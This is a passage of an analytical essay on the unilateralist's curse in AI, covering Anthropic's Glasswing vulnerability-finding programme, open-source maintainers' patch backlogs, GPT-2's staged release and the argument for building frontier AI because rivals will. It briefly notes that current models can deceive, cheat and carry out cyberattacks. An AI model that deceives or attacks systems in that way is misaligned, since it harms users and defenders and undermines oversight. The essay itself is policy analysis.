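Early access is better than locking the model away if the chance of a leak is below 88% when w = 0.9, or below 8% when w = 0.1. Unless a leak is certain, early access is also better under these invented assumptions than a general release, where the share is always 0.5. These comparisons assume the model already exists, so they do not show that the company should have built it.

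The head start also helps only to the extent that defenders can repair flaws before it ends. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of open-source candidates rose by about 15,000, the number of findings that maintainers had received by about 3,500, and the number of patches by 532. Each month of head start therefore produced roughly 100 patches in these projects, however many more flaws the model found. At that pace, the maintainers would need almost four years to patch everything they had received by November. The true backlog is smaller, because some of those reports are wrong or trivial and Anthropic misses some patches.

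Mozilla or Cloudflare would have lost a lot by waiting, because they could assign engineers to the work. Finding more flaws in April instead of October made little difference to an overloaded open-source project if nobody could repair the ones it already knew about.

Some delay was also unplanned. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November but had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many that are real. In June, VulnCheck had asked how many of the waiting flaws attackers would find and use before Anthropic dealt with them. A company that leaves a flaw waiting in a queue makes an error of omission, even if it found the flaw through bold action.

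### Work that fell on maintainers

Anthropic paid for much of the project. It gave away credits, hired six firms to check findings, and gave up whatever it could have earned from an early general release. The partners had agreed to take part, and they did their own repairs on software they profit from.

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people when Anthropic's findings arrived. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. These requests were close to an informed refusal from the people who best understood the burden, and they deserved far more weight than a rival laboratory's silence.

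Checking a vulnerability report takes work even when the report is wrong. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, described how hours of checking had reduced five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings to one low-severity flaw. He had received 45 more reports by November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that VulnCheck lists, the curl project decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine.

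Other evidence is more favorable to the model. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a trial in which professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better.

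The gap between 1% invalid and more than half rejected has several possible causes. curl is one unusually well-examined project, so its remaining bugs may be minor. Testers also check whether a bug is real, while maintainers decide whether it matters for the way people use the program, and only their decision determines whether the report was worth reading. If an unchecked report takes four hours to assess, the 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly would have taken maintainers more than six years of full-time work.

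In early October, Anthropic had put the number of unchecked reports even higher, at nearly 5,000. It later removed duplicates of its own earlier findings, along with some findings it had withdrawn. Because of the duplicates, some maintainers had probably received reports of the same flaw more than once.

### What the opt-in scanner changed

Nobody needs permission to study open-source code, and Anthropic did not ask for it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* requires authorisation for research on closed software but mentions no such requirement for open-source projects. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send everything the model found without checking it first, while others received reports they had not requested.

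On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which scans a project for free if its core maintainers enrol. Anthropic said it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but could check only about 6,000 by hand. Enrolled projects get the model's reports without human review. Their maintainers can say which parts to test and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports or leave. Unchecked findings have no fixed publication deadline, though a 90-day period may begin for a finding if Anthropic later confirms it.

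The scanner moves the work of checking from Anthropic's contractors to maintainers who accept it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as one for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. This spares overloaded volunteers the extra reports, but it also means that the projects that most need help benefit least.

Maintainers' consent covers only the scanner. A maintainer who leaves it goes back to the ordinary process, in which Anthropic still scans the code and sends reports that people have checked. Maintainers can't refuse these reports, and they probably shouldn't be able to, because a refusal would leave the software's users exposed to a flaw that somebody else may find.

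This design is better than strict deference, which would have let one objector stop repairs to everyone else's software. With the scanner, each project controls how much unchecked work it takes on and has no power over the others. The company could have offered this in April, and by May it had good reason to, because projects had asked it to slow down.

In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for groups that secure open-source software. The fund pays in credits for using Claude, which can help a project draft and test patches but don't cover the hours a person spends deciding whether a patch is safe. That review matters because patches written by AI can introduce new flaws, according to research cited by The Hacker News.

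Early access for partners fares well under the conditions for acting alone. The partners agreed to it and bore the burden of their own repairs, Anthropic could withdraw access, and rivals were close behind. Sending reports to open-source projects faster than they could fix the flaws does not meet the condition about who bears the burden, except where maintainers had asked for the reports.

### Two companies choosing defenders

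OpenAI made a similar choice with its Daybreak programme, which gives vetted defenders access to GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised tasks, while the public gets models with stronger safeguards. Anthropic began with partners it had invited, and later let a wider range of security teams apply for its strongest models. In both cases the company decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work, but in October teams were still applying to Anthropic.

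Having two programmes partly solves the problem of one company being too cautious. Suppose each company wrongly refuses 20% of defenders and wrongly accepts 5% of attackers who apply, and their mistakes are independent. Both will refuse a given defender only 4% of the time. But an attacker who applies to both has almost a 10% chance of being accepted by at least one, and with five programmes the chance is 23%. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, because the most trusting company determines who gets access.

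The companies could reduce the risk by warning one another about applicants they suspect. They could share the evidence behind a refusal and let each company judge it, so that no company could veto the others' applicants.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Early access did not prevent a rise in cyberattacks in the autumn. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these are thought to involve AI (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). When Anthropic launched a wider effort to support defenders in October, it conceded that the project had not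 yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

The British report gives little evidence that Glasswing failed. The attackers used cheap open models or bought illicitly resold access to other models. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Repairing obscure flaws in operating systems does little for an organisation that hasn't installed last year's updates. The resale of access is more worrying for Anthropic's approach, since a vetted account is worth more to a reseller than an ordinary one, though the report does not show that anybody resold access to Mythos.

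The low number of exploited flaws is just as hard to interpret. Attackers exploited two of the 442, which VulnCheck sees as evidence that the flaws were never very dangerous. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of all flaws recorded in 2026, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that rate, they would have exploited about six of the 442. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 20, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. The low number could also mean that defenders repaired flaws before attackers could exploit them.

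The project's effect depends on how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April or shown it to nobody. This can't be determined by counting flaws or attacks. Attacks could rise even if the project prevented a much larger increase, and they could also rise if it prevented nothing. The fixes are better evidence, since attackers can no longer exploit Mozilla's 271 flaws or the 629 in open-source projects in updated software. It is unknown whether attackers would have found those flaws in the meantime.

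The ledger could help to answer that last question. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that fixes the details without revealing them. If somebody else later reports or exploits the same flaw, researchers can compare the dates to learn how often, and how quickly, outsiders rediscover the model's findings. The head start mattered if they do so often, but if they rarely do, withholding the model might have protected people nearly as well. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. But Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches and takes the dates from its own records, so outsiders can't rely on the comparison unless Anthropic posts each hash on the day of the finding.

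## The historical record and self-serving exceptions

The releases discussed so far are too recent for their full effects to be known, but the principle of conformity can also be judged against a longer historical record. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this record might not support the principle. Mavericks and dissidents often began what people now regard as progress, against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. If everyone had always conformed, the world might be no better off.

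### Ellsberg and other dissenters

Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read them presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone able to leak the papers, he would have expected to lose and kept quiet.

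Bostrom and colleagues reply that he could have imagined a wider vote, since many outsiders might have wanted to know. But an actor who can choose the voters can usually find a group that agrees with him. A better defence of the leak is that his colleagues' silence was weak evidence against it, because they risked prosecution if they spoke and some had worked on the policies the papers exposed.

In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein (2020) makes the stronger claim that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs. He cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jewish workers from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

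Hornbein says plenty of forces already hold such people back. Most people dislike disagreeing with a group, stay loyal to their friends and fear punishment, from a missed promotion to execution. Finding a better way of doing things is also hard. A general rule of conformity would hold people back further, so he wants opponents of an action to argue from its specific harms. He accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but thinks people there already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone matter little.

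Some of his examples don't test the principle, which applies only when everyone involved wants the common good. Slaveholders and Nazi officials did not, so Tubman and Schindler had no reason to defer to them. One reader of the essay raised the same objection about Ellsberg, whose colleagues had their own conduct to hide. Semmelweis is a better example, because most of the doctors who rejected his advice presumably wanted their patients to live.

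The nuclear cases in the 2016 article also count against Hornbein's view of weapons. Four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They acted for what they saw as the common good, in a field where everyone knew the danger. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether they were right.

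### Why the record can mislead

People may also remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget the rest. Suppose 100 people act alone, and 20 do good while 80 do harm. If historians record half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, readers will learn of ten successes and eight failures, and conclude that acting alone usually works. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may have been rarer than the failures but more extreme. In that case the successes could still outweigh the failures, so counting famous cases can't show whether acting alone has done more good than harm.

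Several of Hornbein's readers replied that technology has changed the stakes. If the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later, but a future invention might do irreversible damage. Another reader answered that every age has thought its inventions uniquely dangerous. That is a fair warning against panic, but nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone, so the historical record is a poor guide to the worst risks.

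Even if acting alone has done more good than harm in the past, people today may do too much of it. When fear of the Church kept most scholars quiet, the unilateralist's curse may have brought the number of new ideas closer to the right level. Scientists now win prizes for originality and for being first, so Bostrom and colleagues think the old bias against acting alone may have disappeared from science, leaving little to offset the curse.

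This matters for AI because most of Hornbein's heroes suffered, or risked suffering, for what they did. In the five-actor model, a private loss restrains actors much as the principle of conformity does, while a private gain makes harmful steps more likely. History therefore gives some support to people who act alone at a personal loss, but much less to those who expect a reward.

One reader of the essay proposed a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Forecasts are more convincing when people who rarely agree reach the same answer, so a group benefits when its members form their own opinions and then combine them before anyone acts. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines.

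### GPT-2, a case from 2019

In an episode from the early history of language models, some people deferred and others refused to. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared misuse, so it withheld the full model and released a much smaller one. It called this an experiment, and *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) quotes its admission that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

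Outsiders soon tried to build their own versions of GPT-2. Connor Leahy trained a model of the same size, 1.5 billion parameters, on cloud computing chips and described the work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He announced his plan to release the model before doing so, which gave people time to object, and they persuaded him to keep it private. In his *Addendum*, he thanked everyone who had argued with him. He also conceded that his model was weaker than OpenAI's, but thought that releasing it could still have some effect and would undermine his message.

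Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, replicated GPT-2 and released their version that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they reasoned that if two people with no experience of language modelling could copy GPT-2, many others could too. They also argued that such models were the best available tools for countering machine-written text. OpenAI released its full model in November. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a staged release.

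Leahy's decision had little downside and protected people for two months at most, because a similar model was public by August. But it showed that a stranger with no obligation to OpenAI would listen to objections and change his mind. That precedent may have had some value, though nobody can measure it. His procedure was also good, because he got reasons from people who had thought about the question instead of guessing what their silence meant.

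The lasting benefit of the students' refusal to defer came mainly from their data. To train their model, they had built an open version of OpenAI's dataset. In 2023, people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*. The students could have released the dataset and withheld the model, which would have kept most of this benefit even if OpenAI's fears had been justified.

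GPT-2 is not known to have done serious harm, so withholding it probably prevented little. OpenAI couldn't have known this in February, so its caution wasn't foolish. But the case shows how little one actor's restraint achieves when others can easily copy the work. If GPT-2 had been dangerous, Leahy's caution would have protected nobody once the students published.

### Building because others will

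Some people make a much more consequential version of the students' argument that others could do the same. They say a careful company should build the most powerful AI systems because less careful companies will build them anyway.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice when war broke out in 1939. He had at first kept quiet about the chain reaction, but he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues about his discovery, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after coming to believe that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

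Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains the clearest statement of the argument as it applies to AI. Its premise is that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

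To justify building, the argument also needs premises that are harder to check. Rivals must be likely to build dangerous systems whatever this company does. The company must really be more careful than they are, and its care must reduce the total risk by more than its participation adds.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In the policy, the company also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses and careless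 rivals race on, "has not yet arisen".

The standard model of the curse can't refute this argument, because it assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, while Anthropic claims that it matters who builds. But a company can misjudge its own carefulness as easily as the value of a publication. If five companies each estimate how careful they are, those that most overrate themselves will be the most confident that they ought to build. All five could believe that they are more careful than average.

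### Testing the argument

Building AI is very different from paying to release a safety tool. In September 2026, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company had told investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. It went public in November. Its leaders may be sincere, but they have an enormous incentive to believe that the world needs them to build AI.

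AI developers have also heard warnings from people who know the technology well. Trent (2026) recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Coxon's resignation comes close to an informed refusal. Hubinger's estimate doesn't, because someone can think AI is very dangerous and still believe it would be more dangerous without Anthropic. But both men stated their concerns, so a builder can't explain them away as it could explain away silence.

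Because the possible harm is so large, the argument depends heavily on what rivals would do. Suppose building has a 90% chance of doing good and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Building is then worthwhile only if the same catastrophe is likely enough to happen even if the actor holds back, and the earlier condition for acting despite uncertainty gives the minimum probability.

| Harm compared with the benefit | If staying out would lose the whole benefit | If others would provide half of the benefit |
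|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 55% | 78% |
| 100 times | 91% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 times | 99.1% | 99.6% |

If the catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, the company needs to be more than 91% sure that the catastrophe would happen without its help. Rotblat's mistake about Germany shows how hard it is to judge a rival's progress, even for an expert with good intentions.

The company's own work also affects that chance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Suppose Anthropic's research and example would cut the total risk by a fifth if the speed of progress stayed the same. If its participation also speeds up the race enough to raise the risk by more than a quarter, the net effect is harmful. Nobody has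 measured either effect.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. He considers Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate, so getting rivals to match them would not make up for a faster race.

### The company's reply

Amodei says Anthropic wants to show that careful practices are possible and make rivals compete on them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says critics mistake this strategy for an attempt to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. The company publishes safety methods that others can adopt. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in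 the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure.

Safety research also needs capable models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment on that year's models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn what goes wrong by studying them. A company that had stayed out of the field would have depended on others for access to such models and couldn't have given defenders an early start, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

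Anthropic has since accepted some commercial disadvantages that a purely commercial company would probably have avoided. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

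There are signs that others may follow. Trent reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed the September essay within hours. Amodei says a White House accord has since recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to Anthropic's, including having outside evaluators inside companies. He also wants laws that would bind both Anthropic and its rivals. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop".

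This reply makes a reasonable case for having a careful company near the frontier, but a weaker one for having that company lead. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind, and a company in second place could study nearly the same models while speeding up development less. Anthropic could answer that if every careful company aimed for second place, a careless one would always be first. That is true, but it only justifies keeping up with careless rivals.

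The six-week delay also weakens the claim that one company can't slow down alone. If Anthropic can wait six weeks without losing its influence, the question is how much longer it could wait. Amodei's concern about authoritarian states doesn't rule out a longer delay either, since by Mowshowitz's account, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### Guarding against motivated exceptions

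An actor that wants to proceed can use almost any of the conditions for acting alone to justify doing so. It can claim that the others are silent because they are uninformed, that the harm is inevitable, or that its own motives are unusually good. Some of these claims will be true, so the aim is to make them easier for other people to check.

A good start is to write down what the actor stands to gain or lose. Ellsberg could have written that he might go to prison, while an AI company would have to write that it expects to earn a great deal of money. When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, its policy requires it to analyze competitors and the benefits of continuing, but not to estimate what it would earn. Adding that estimate would help readers judge how much to discount the rest of the analysis.

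Calls for restraint need the same scrutiny. Trent argues that slowing the frontier protects whoever is already ahead. Anthropic's proposals may still be right, but a leader that asks everyone to slow down should say what it would gain if they agreed.

The actor should also look for people who considered the step and refused. Leahy did this with little effort by announcing his plan in public. A company could interview researchers who resigned over safety or turned down its job offers, and publish their strongest objections alongside its decision. Anthropic already promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. It also shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees. That is useful, but current employees have more reason to approve of its strategy than people who left.

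People find it harder to explain away bad news if they have said in advance what would change their decision. The laboratory with the error-reporting method could write down, before testing, how much improvement on tasks unrelated to safety would stop it from publishing. Its promise would be weaker if it said only "We would stop" without specifying what evidence would be enough.

Anthropic's policy makes more specific commitments for two situations. If the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models are careful, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But if a careless rival is close behind, or the evidence is unclear, Anthropic does not commit to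 a delay. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but those are the cases in which it would be most tempted to continue.

The 2023 pledge shows that even a specific promise may not last. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A company could make such promises more credible by letting outsiders judge whether the conditions have been met, and by waiting several months before weakening the policy. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to improve future models is short and experimental, but its evaluators can at least check whether the company keeps to it.

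Outside review matters most when the builder profits and the harm could be extreme. Anthropic's policy says outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms. It requires a review only when a risk report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information, although the company's oversight trust can request one at other times. Since September, Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

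None of these reviewers can stop the company. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. If the argument about rivals plays a major part, the board and the trust must also approve. The company could appoint several independent reviewers and agree beforehand to follow the majority, so that no single reviewer has a veto. The policy says that third parties overseeing all the leading developers would probably be best. They could also check the premise that a company's rivals are less careful, which no company can judge fairly for itself.
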